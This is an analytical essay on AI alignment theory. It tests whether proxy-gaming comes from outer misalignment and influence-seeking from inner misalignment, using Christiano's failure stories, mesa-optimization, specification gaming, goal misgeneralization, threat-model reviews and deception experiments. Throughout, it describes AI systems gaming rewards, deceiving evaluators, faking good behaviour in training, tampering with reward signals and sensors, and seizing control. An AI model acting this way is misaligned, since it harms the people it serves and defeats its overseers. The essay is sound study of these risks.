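# Where the pairing of proxy-gaming with outer misalignment and influence-seeking with inner misalignment breaks down

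## The two failure stories and the two alignment problems

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Two texts from 2019 supplied much of the field's vocabulary for failure. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, published in March, describes two ways advanced AI could go badly wrong. In the first, AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want. In the second, they pursue influence for themselves. Three months later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and the goal the trained system actually has.

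The pairing is the intuitive view that proxy-gaming comes from outer misalignment and influence-seeking comes from inner misalignment. A proxy correlates with the intended goal in familiar conditions but can stop doing so, and proxy-gaming means scoring well on a proxy at the goal's expense. Influence-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or one's own future, whether as an end or a means.

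### Training by reward

Both texts assume that developers build AI systems by machine learning. A developer starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network receives an observation (a camera image, a question, the state of a game) and produces an action. The rule it follows to get from observations to actions is called its policy. A scoring procedure then gives the action, or a whole series of actions, a number called the reward. The scorer may be a few lines of code, a human rater, or a second network trained to predict human ratings. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The range of situations the network encounters during training is called the training distribution.

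The developer chooses the reward and, to a large extent, the training situations, but nobody directly chooses the goal that the finished policy pursues, if it pursues one. Training affects that goal only through the actions it leads to in situations that occur during training. Two policies with quite different goals will therefore get the same reward if they act alike in those situations.

### Christiano's two stories

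Part I of the essay has the title "You get what you measure". Christiano's opening example is a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages, see which ones work, and keep those. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is another matter. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so trial and error has nothing to work on, and the helper needs to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good outcome. Christiano gives five contrasts of this kind:

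| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading a person | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making a person feel less uncertain | Giving that person more knowledge of the world |
| Raising life satisfaction as people report it | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering the count of reported crimes | Preventing crimes |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing that person's real control over resources |

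Institutions already lean towards the left-hand column. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search through vastly more strategies than people can, but needs a measurable target to do so. People will try to use this power by building proxies for what they care about, and Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from those things over time. In his story, companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, which eventually means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Advisers end up manipulating investors into thinking their money has had an effect on the world.

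For a while people notice these problems and patch the proxies. Then the patching becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and it too comes to depend on trial and error aimed at some measurable objective. A country that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

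Part II concerns patterns that expand their own influence. His everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Training keeps whichever policies perform well. Once policies understand the world well enough, an influence-seeking policy will perform well too, because good performance is a good way to get influence. Developers keep and deploy systems that perform well, and trust them with more. Developers therefore cannot use the training score to tell such a policy apart from one that simply does the task.

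Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would stumble on influence-seeking policies. They might be common because a wide variety of goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training makes small changes to policies that already work, so it might settle on a roughly correct conception of the goal before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to raise the score. But if that conception is still imperfect by then, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a small improvement in the conception would. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost all of the time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

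Testing does not obviously help, because if developers give more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining power. Early on, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look as harmless as possible. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on the systems no longer gain by behaving well. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems that survive are too sophisticated to remove. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but he also allows for a quiet version in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

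The two stories describe the same world, in which the influence-seekers of Part II emerge among the failing proxies of Part I. Christiano remarks that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano's essay doesn't use the phrases "outer alignment" or "inner alignment". Hubinger and colleagues arrived at the distinction by asking what happens when a learned system is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for example if the network compares possible plans before acting. They call the training algorithm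 the base optimizer and its criterion, such as the reward, the base objective. They call the learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective.

The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The first is called "outer" because the gap is between the machine learning system and the humans outside it, and the second is called "inner" because the gap is entirely within the system.

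If one assumes that the learned optimizer does as well as possible by its own objective, the relation between the two objectives takes a compact form:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the parameters and π<sub>θ</sub> is the resulting policy. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, O<sub>base</sub>. The policy is whatever scores best on the mesa-objective, O<sub>mesa</sub>. Because O<sub>mesa</sub> does not appear in the expression that training maximizes, training shapes the learned goal only through behaviour. It can therefore select any O<sub>mesa</sub> that produces high-scoring behaviour on the training distribution.

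For example, developers might train an agent to get through mazes by giving it a reward of 1 for reaching a door. If every door in the training mazes is red, then "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to a door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that goes to the red object pseudo-aligned, even though its behaviour has nothing to do with seeking influence.

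They also offer biological evolution as an analogy, but warn that it will not stand up to intense scrutiny. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet it produced humans who care about food, company and much else, and who sometimes decide not to have children.

Their definition of inner alignment applies only to learned systems that run an internal search with an explicit objective. It is hard to establish whether a given network does this, and later writers mostly dropped the requirement.

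### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Two further terms describe failures without assuming internal search. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, the designers wanted a simulated boat to finish a race quickly. To encourage progress, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Rewards based on human judgement can fail in the same way. An agent learning to grasp objects from human feedback placed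 its hand between the camera and the object, which made the evaluators think it had a grip.

In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three conditions: the system behaves well in training; in a new situation, it is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well; and its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition is about behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

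The running example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know beforehand. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. During training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward, doing far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past rewards. In a separate test, the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. This was also a failure to generalize, but it was a failure of capability and comparatively harmless.

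The difference affects what a developer can do about the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating those results. Better predictions would probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions could make things worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

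These terms have become the usual way to explain how misalignment arises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as possible causes. As an example of misspecification, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Shah and colleagues note that people often call problems of incorrect feedback "outer" and problems of underspecified feedback, which fits several goals equally well, "inner". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly.

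### A test for the cause

Because several vocabularies overlap, it helps to use a single test for where a failure came from, based on the feedback the system actually received in training. If any of that feedback rewarded an output that a competent and well-meaning system would not choose, the failure counts as a reward error. If all of it was right, and the system competently pursued some other goal in new situations, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Other definitions of outer and inner misalignment sort some cases differently, but this one has the advantage of relying on what actually happened.

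The Lego task involves a reward error, because the agent was rewarded during training for flipping the block. The sphere task is a case of goal misgeneralization, because every reward was correct and the anti-expert arrived only after training. This classification doesn't depend on what the designers *would* have rewarded in situations that never came up, because rewards that nobody gave had no effect on the parameters. It doesn't depend on motives either, so a useful answer deserves its reward even if the system gave it only to win the developers' trust.

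The word "any" is a weak point. Human raters always make some mistakes, and one mistaken rating among millions is enough to classify a failure as a reward error, even though that rating probably changed nothing. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* has a looser version that works better. It distinguishes failures caused primarily by incorrect training rewards from those caused primarily by inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method that determine how a policy behaves beyond its training data. Judging which cause was primary is sometimes hard, but it is unavoidable for systems that learn from large amounts of human feedback.

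Shah and colleagues ran into this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If the raters had seen few harmful questions, the model may have learned "give an informative answer" from feedback that was correct for the questions they saw. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

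### Two questions and four cells

The pairing looks natural at first. Part I of Christiano's essay begins with a bad measure, which is almost by definition an outer alignment problem when it serves as a training objective. Part II begins with a system whose goal has nothing to do with the measure. Improving the measure would not remove the danger, since an influence-seeking policy would do well on the improved measure too. That sounds like inner misalignment, and the terminology adds to this impression. Christiano describes Part II as an instance of "optimization daemons", an older term for unwanted optimizers that arise inside a larger optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they hoped to replace that framework with their own.

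But the pairing joins two questions that have separate answers. Where did the error enter training? And what does the resulting system pursue? The test above answers the question about training and leaves the other one open. Crossing the two gives four cells, each with a plain example:

| | The system pursues a proxy | The system seeks influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Some training feedback was wrong** | A boat circles to hit green blocks instead of finishing the race (Krakovna and colleagues) | Automated companies that optimize for profit capture their regulators (*What failure looks like*) |
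| **All training feedback was right** | An agent follows its partner to the wrong spheres (Shah and colleagues) | A deceptive system behaves well in training and later subverts oversight (Shah and colleagues) |

The companies come from Part I, the story about measurement. Profit was supposed to stand for value to consumers, but control over a regulator also raises profit, so a system that learns from profit is rewarded for gaining that control. The deceptive system comes from a thought experiment by Shah and colleagues. It has an undesired goal and knows enough to predict that its operators would shut it down if it acted badly. During training it behaves exactly as a well-meaning system would, so even flawless feedback doesn't show which of the two training has produced.

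The entries are not equally strong evidence. Researchers trained the boat and the sphere-visiting agent and observed their failures, but the entries in the influence-seeking column are a forecast and a hypothetical.

According to the pairing, failures belong in the top left and bottom right cells. A failure in either of the other cells is a crossed case, because its cause belongs to one half of the pairing and its behaviour to the other. If the pairing means that each cause produces only the behaviour paired with it, one clear crossed case refutes it. The agent that follows its partner already looks like such a case, unless a defender narrows proxy-gaming to proxies that somebody deliberately chose to measure. A looser reading, that each cause *usually* produces the behaviour paired with it, is compatible with a few crossed cases. Evidence for or against that reading would come from how often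 crossed cases occur and whether they become more common as systems grow more capable.

The choice of reading affects how a developer responds after catching a system seeking influence. A developer who holds the strict reading will conclude that the reward was fine and look for another remedy, perhaps training in a wider range of situations, which Shah and colleagues suggest as a natural defence against goal misgeneralization. But if the reward was in fact reinforcing influence-seeking, a wider range of situations under the same reward would give the system more ways to practise it.

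## How firmly the stories and the problems were ever paired

Christiano came closest to a strict pairing in the comments under his essay, not in the essay itself. Most later writers who classified his two stories as outer and inner misalignment added qualifications that those labels leave out.

### Christiano's comments

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained in a comment on *What failure looks like* that its wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in these scenarios, and he cited a Vox article that had made this mistake. Christiano agreed that robot armies are important in Part II. He did not consider them a short-term concern in Part I, where he wrote that the only problem is specifying goals. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having them choose actions that lead to videos people would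 rate as acceptable. When things go wrong in Part I, the videos still look fine because the problems involve facts too complicated for people to understand. He concluded that one should "only be concerned about your AI killing everyone because of inner alignment / optimization daemons".

This claim is about killing, which is much narrower than influence-seeking, so it only resembles the strict reading. Part I already includes companies that capture regulators and people who lose their hold on power. The claim was also a forecast of the failures Christiano thought most likely, as his exchange with Shulman shows. Shulman raised Christiano's earlier warning that an AI trained on ratings of what its sensors show could do better by controlling the sensors. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that a weaker AI could notice and penalize. He expected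 this defence to fail eventually, but quite late, so he left room for a bad objective to end in violence.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, brought up the boat that circles to hit green blocks. He argued that if wanting green blocks could make a system seek influence, the boat should finish the race properly to fool its supervisors, and it does not. Christiano answered that he worried mostly that selection during training, together with chance, would produce influence-seeking, and less about systems that are given a goal and discover that influence is the best way to achieve it. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, then explained the concern in terms of inner alignment, saying that a system might seek influence even if the training goal penalizes it.

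This exchange is the best textual support for the pairing, but Christiano's "mostly" means he was only claiming that one route is more worrying than the other. He set aside one crossed case, in which a badly specified goal leads to influence-seeking, but he did not say it was impossible.

The essay itself supports the strict reading even less. Christiano wrote that the concern in Part II does not rest on a detailed story about machine learning. The influence-seeking pattern might be inside one computer or spread across an economy of interacting agents, and the trial and error might be engineers adjusting an automated company. An economy has no single training objective, so it is unclear what inner misalignment would mean in that version of Part II.

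About two years later, under his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked Christiano whether Part I of the essay was the case where people get what they measure and Part II the case where they don't. Christiano said yes, but he also said he was agnostic about whether AI systems will pursue the measured objectives used in training or unrelated values that arise during learning. He thought a complicated mix was more likely than either, and the answer did not seem to him to matter much.

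Ngo then pointed out that the essay also distinguishes the stories by their outcomes, a whimper and a bang. Christiano replied that the two parts differ in several ways, which he believed were correlated "but not at all perfectly". He thought the whimper might end abruptly, for instance if people eventually tried to replace the deployed systems and failed.

Christiano also described how the first story can turn into the second. A system might learn to aim for whatever its evaluators will rate highly, but training leaves open whether it should optimize the data that reaches the training algorithm, the data that people store, or the data that enters the sensors. In the limit, he wrote, this leads to maximizing influence and fades continuously into the second story. Such a system starts out gaming a proxy and becomes an influence-seeker without ever picking up a goal unrelated to its training.

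Christiano's later view weakens the pairing further. A commenter had argued that bad measures alone do not cause a permanent catastrophe, because people can correct them, as YouTube did when it modified its click-maximizing recommendation algorithm to learn from human feedback. The commenter concluded that misaligned AI becomes permanent only if it seeks power. Christiano replied, in a remark that another reader copied to the comments on *What failure looks like*, that he considers catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" to be a form of misaligned power-seeking, and that he thinks power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. Without it, he sees mainly a missed opportunity to use AI for hard problems such as improving governance, and he puts this in the same category as failures of the education system.

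If that is right, both stories involve influence-seeking whenever they end in catastrophe, and the pairing could only be about where the influence-seeking comes from.

### Seven takeover scenarios

*Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. It explicitly calls Part I an outer alignment failure because the systems' goals match badly chosen objectives, such as reducing reported crimes. It calls Part II an inner alignment failure because the systems learn unrelated objectives, such as not getting shut down, and seek influence as a means to them.

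Taken alone, these two entries look like the pairing. The other five do not follow the pattern:

| Scenario | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| Part I of Christiano's essay | Outer |
| A later Christiano story, in which AI systems seize control of their sensors | Outer |
| Production Web, Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that maximize output | Outer |
| Flash Economy, a faster version of Critch's story | Outer |
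| Part II of Christiano's essay | Inner |
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent | Either |
| One system gradually pulls ahead of its competitors | Either |

AI systems take control in all seven stories, but Clarke and Martin attributed only Part II to inner misalignment alone. Their classification therefore includes several stories that break the pairing, in which systems trained on a bad objective gain control while pursuing it.

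Clarke and Martin added in a footnote that it isn't crucial to Part II whether the training objective was outer aligned, so their "inner" label doesn't imply that it was.

They also doubted that the distinction always matters in practice. If a single system suddenly became superintelligent, they were unsure whether the type of misalignment would affect how events played out. Either type of system would strongly seek influence and be able to seize it. One possible difference they suggested is that an outer-misaligned system might have a goal that people can understand, which could make it easier to bargain with or threaten early in its development.

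For slower takeovers, Clarke and Martin did expect the cause to matter. The systems in Part II don't have to keep the world looking good by any human measure, so people would lose control sooner. In Part I, the measures are rich enough that harming people would be hard to hide, and they gave perhaps even odds that the systems would leave some humans alone. These judgements are about imagined scenarios, but they give a reason to keep the distinction even if the pairing fails.

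Clarke and Martin also tied Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to a narrower set of scenarios than he intended, writing that it elaborated on Part II. In a comment on their classification, Rohin Shah replied that Carlsmith's analysis applied to all of the scenarios. Carlsmith agreed, and said he had meant it to cover both inner and outer misalignment, provided the systems end up seeking power. He argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with a problematic objective will tend to seek power however it came to have that objective.

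Clarke had also run a survey of AI safety and governance researchers with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents gave Part I an average probability of 18% and Part II 16%. Researchers evidently took both stories seriously, but these figures don't measure how many accepted the pairing.

### DeepMind's table

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a November 2022 literature review by Kenton and colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team, is the most direct check on the pairing. It classifies ten threat models, meaning accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, by their technical cause and, separately, by their path to catastrophe. These are almost the same two questions that the pairing joins.

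The possible causes were specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues had contrasted a month earlier. The feedback test used here comes from the review by Kenton and colleagues, who used it to tell the two apart.

One possible path was misaligned power-seeking, in which a system seeks power because power gives it more options for achieving a goal its designers did not intend. The other was complicated interactions between multiple systems that society depends on and cannot easily stop.

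Five of the ten threat models have not come up yet in this discussion:

- Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would take control of the signal that delivers its reward.
- Ajeya Cotra describes a single model, trained on human feedback across many tasks, that ends up overthrowing its developers.
- Rohin Shah treats training as a search through programs, which finds one that plans towards the wrong goal.
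- Nate Soares predicts that AI capabilities will generalize further than the techniques meant to align them.
- Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce deceptive systems that behave well only for the sake of some other goal.

The remaining five are Christiano's two stories, Carlsmith's report, Critch's Production Web and Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Kenton and colleagues placed them as follows:

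| | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned power-seeking** | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (Part II), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| **Interaction of multiple systems** | Critch, Christiano (Part I) | ? | ? |

The strict reading would put every threat model in the bottom left or top right cell. Four of the ten are there, including Part I. Part II is not, because Kenton and colleagues filed it under both causes. Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, suggests why when it summarizes Part II as starting out like Part I and then adding the complication that AI systems could develop goals of their own.

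The other models in the middle cell combine the causes differently. Ngo expects rewards to track human preferences imperfectly, so an AI trained to make money might manipulate markets. He also expects the resulting goals to generalize to larger scales. In Cotra's model, the AI might aim to maximize reward or might generalize to some other goal. Either way, seizing power would let it achieve its goal.

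Kenton and colleagues noted in a parenthesis that all five of these models would still hold if one of the two causes were absent. For Part II, this is easy to accept if the faulty reward is absent, because an influence-seeking policy would still score well on the correct one. It is harder to accept if goal misgeneralization is absent, because the faulty reward would then have to produce the influence-seeking by itself, and Christiano had said that this route was not his main worry.

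Kenton and colleagues called the question marks in the bottom row potential gaps in the literature, so they are not evidence that goal misgeneralization cannot lead there. They said they would like to see threat models that fill these gaps, and admitted that they had not analysed the multiple-systems case very much. That row also doesn't match proxy-gaming exactly, since interacting systems might also seek influence. Because the review covered the most popular writings, its counts show what authors have argued, not how often each combination would occur.

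The team also described the threat model its members considered most likely if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. They attributed the risk to both causes, but somewhat more to goal misgeneralization. In their model, a system that plans by comparing outcomes seeks power and hides its intentions, and its goal is wrong *mostly* because of goal misgeneralization. This matches the looser reading of the pairing, at least for influence-seeking.

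It did not persuade everyone. A commenter argued that the most typical examples of *both* causes lead to Part I, because human feedback already rewards actions that deceive the evaluators, even when the system has no plan to gain power. One of the review's authors, speaking only for himself, guessed that a misalignment catastrophe was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Neither had data to settle the question.

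### Where Cohen and colleagues belong

Only one entry in the table crosses the pairing and has a single cause. Kenton and colleagues classified Cohen and colleagues' argument as specification gaming alone, with power-seeking as the path. If they are right, a prominent threat model directly contradicts the strict reading. If the cause is instead goal misgeneralization, the entry belongs in the cell where the pairing would put it.

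An intern at the French organization EffiSciences, who compiled a cheat sheet of AI risk models in 2023, thought Cohen's argument was more like goal misgeneralization. Cohen's comments on *Threat Model Literature Review* lend this some support. The reviewers had asked why his agent would aim for reward when it might misgeneralize and pursue something else. Cohen answered that his paper's central discussion is fundamentally about how goals generalize. The agent's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that it is rewarded for the state of the world and the hypothesis that it is rewarded for the signal reporting that state. He added that an agent convinced of the first hypothesis would not tamper with its reward, but that he wouldn't call this misgeneralization, because the first hypothesis is a perfectly valid interpretation of past rewards.

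By the feedback test, the same agent with the same motive could fall into either category, depending on when it starts tampering. If the signal was accurate throughout training and the agent interferes with it only afterwards, all of the training feedback was right, and the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. If the agent tampers while it is still learning, the corrupted signal rewards the tampering, and that is a reward error. Cohen's agent runs experiments to find out which hypothesis is true, so tampering during learning is a natural way to read the case, and DeepMind's placement is defensible.

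Other placements are uncertain too. The literature review calls Soares's argument somewhat ambiguous about whether it also involves specification gaming. In a later comment on *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a supporter of the scheme discussed another of Soares's arguments, that deception is hard to separate from general capability. The supporter would probably classify it as specification gaming, but thought goal misgeneralization was also possible.

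None of these writers supports the strict reading. Christiano's 2019 comments support a fairly strong version of the looser one, but his later remarks describe only an imperfect correlation. Clarke and Martin support the pairing as a description of Christiano's two stories, but not as a rule about takeovers in general. Kenton and colleagues support the looser reading for influence-seeking, and treat goal misgeneralization as the larger of its two causes. Carlsmith's argument is neutral about the cause, and Cohen's doesn't fit either reading well. They disagree mainly about how much influence-seeking a faulty reward could produce on its own.

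## Influence-seeking that the training reward pays for

A faulty reward can teach a system to seek influence even if the system learns exactly what the reward teaches. This could happen in three ways. The reward might measure a form of influence directly, such as votes or audience size. Influence might help the system score well on some other measure. Or overseers might judge only the behaviour they can see, and so reward the system for hiding the rest. In all three cases the error is in the training feedback, but under the pairing, this behaviour would count as a sign of inner misalignment. Experiments so far mostly concern the first case, and the evidence for the other two depends on argument.

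### Sales, votes and audiences

*What failure looks like* describes companies that capture their regulators in pursuit of profit. Profit is a poor measure of value to consumers, but it is also purchasing power, so a company that maximizes it accumulates a general means of control whether or not consumers benefit. Votes and audience figures are likewise supposed to show that a candidate or publisher serves the public, but they also measure how many people the candidate or publisher can influence. Training a system on one of these numbers rewards influence-seeking directly, so the system doesn't have to arrive at it by chance.

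In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on rewards of this kind. The models had three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. For each item, a model wrote two messages along with its reasoning. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of twenty people with different personas, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler method trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

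El and Zou trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on a separate 1,024. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material for false claims and other harms. These are the results for text feedback, where the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
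|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 where the article had reported at least 78. The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

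The effects are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Under the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 points in sales and its misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14% rise came from training with text feedback and is about a third of a percentage point in absolute terms.

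Two rows also fit poorly with the idea that the models succeeded through dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional sales, and the simulated readers came to prefer Llama's social media posts even though they contained less disinformation than before. All of these comparisons are with the untrained model, so they can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training on the model's own messages.

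*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports attempts to change how often a language model deceives when it has a business incentive to do so. The model's deception rate was 51% before training. Neither a reward for business outcomes nor a reward based on grading the deception itself clearly raised that rate, though some estimates rose by up to 8 points. One form of honesty training lowered it to 40%. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made the model's lies more successful whether the grading favoured business or honesty, so the researchers attributed that change to the dialogues and not to the direction of the reward. They warned that their null results apply only to the amount of training and the frequency of reward they tried, so the experiment does not show that business rewards are harmless.

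Other work gives models a business objective in the prompt, without any training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts added that the model's primary objective was to maximize profitability, while warning it against both needless alarms and missed risks.

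Across 3,600 trials, this addition cut the share of reviews that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The share that simply accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points overall, but the rise exceeded 15 points for two models and was close to zero for three others. In a follow-up study with four models, a safety objective had almost no effect, but an instruction to use sound business judgement had about as much effect as the profit objective.

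A board that hears about fewer problems has less control over its company, so the result is relevant to influence. But because So's trials changed the models' instructions and not their training, they show how some models interpret an order to pursue profit and can't show that a profit reward would make a model seek anything. The same caveat applies to simulations in which a model runs a business and receives its profit target in the prompt.

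El and Zou's experiment is therefore the closest thing to a demonstration, though a modest one. The reward did favour gaining influence over an audience, and it presumably reinforced some messages that an honest writer would not have sent. But the models did not acquire anything they could use later, because each episode ended once the message had won or lost a single comparison.

### Control as an investment

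Influence becomes more valuable when a system can use it again. Consider an AI system that runs a trading company and receives the company's profit as its reward. In each of two periods it can trade honestly and earn 10. Alternatively, it can spend some of its early earnings on control over the market, perhaps by winning over the official who licenses its competitors. It then earns less in the first period and much more in the second:

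| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trade | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Buying control | 8 | 20 | 28 |

If training rewards the total profit from both periods, buying control earns more than honest trade, 28 to 20. If it rewards only the first period's profit, honest trade earns more, 10 to 8, and every attempt to buy control makes further attempts less likely. Profit is an equally poor measure of what the owners want in both versions. The versions differ in their time horizon, meaning how long after an action its results still count toward its reward.

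Many training algorithms discount later rewards instead of cutting them off. If a reward in the second period counts for a fraction γ of its value, buying control comes out ahead when

$$8 + 20\gamma > 10 + 10\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma > 0.2$$

So in this example, training would favour buying control even if it counted only a quarter of the second period's profit. The gap widens over longer horizons. If control keeps earning 20 a period, the undiscounted totals over ten periods are 188 with control and 100 without it.

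A reward can only reinforce a strategy that the system tries. A system that learns purely by trial and error would have to buy control during training and remain in the same episode long enough to collect the 20, whereas one that plans ahead could work out the strategy before trying it. If training covers only single periods, a system might still learn to pursue profit in general and buy control once its owners let it run for longer. The feedback test classifies this failure as goal misgeneralization because all the feedback the system received favoured honest trade, even though profit was a bad measure all along.

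A short horizon therefore offers real but limited protection. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, imagines an AI police service that minimizes the number of complaints before the end of the day. It would have no reason to run an advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless, because that would take effect too late. But it might still offer better protection to people who don't file complaints. In a comment on the essay, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that developers would stick to such systems, because long-term planning on open-ended problems can bring large economic, political or military gains, which creates a strong incentive to build systems that do it.

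Developers may also lengthen the horizon to *fix* proxy-gaming. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, includes a financial adviser that puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. The account balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. The obvious repair is to wait and penalize the adviser heavily if the investment turns out to be a fraud. This teaches the adviser to avoid anything that people will later recognize as fraud. But its reward now depends on what people find out next year, so it has a reason to care about who will be looking and what they will be able to see. In the trading example, the same repair means training on the total instead of the first column.

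### Takeovers in pursuit of the measure

In Christiano's later story, this logic leads to a takeover. AI systems run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer judge the systems' plans, so they judge the results. Each time a system cheats, people add sensors, audits and penalties. For a long time the world is safe and prosperous by every available measure. Eventually the systems take over the reporting to secure good reports permanently. They put security holes into sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill people who try to intervene.

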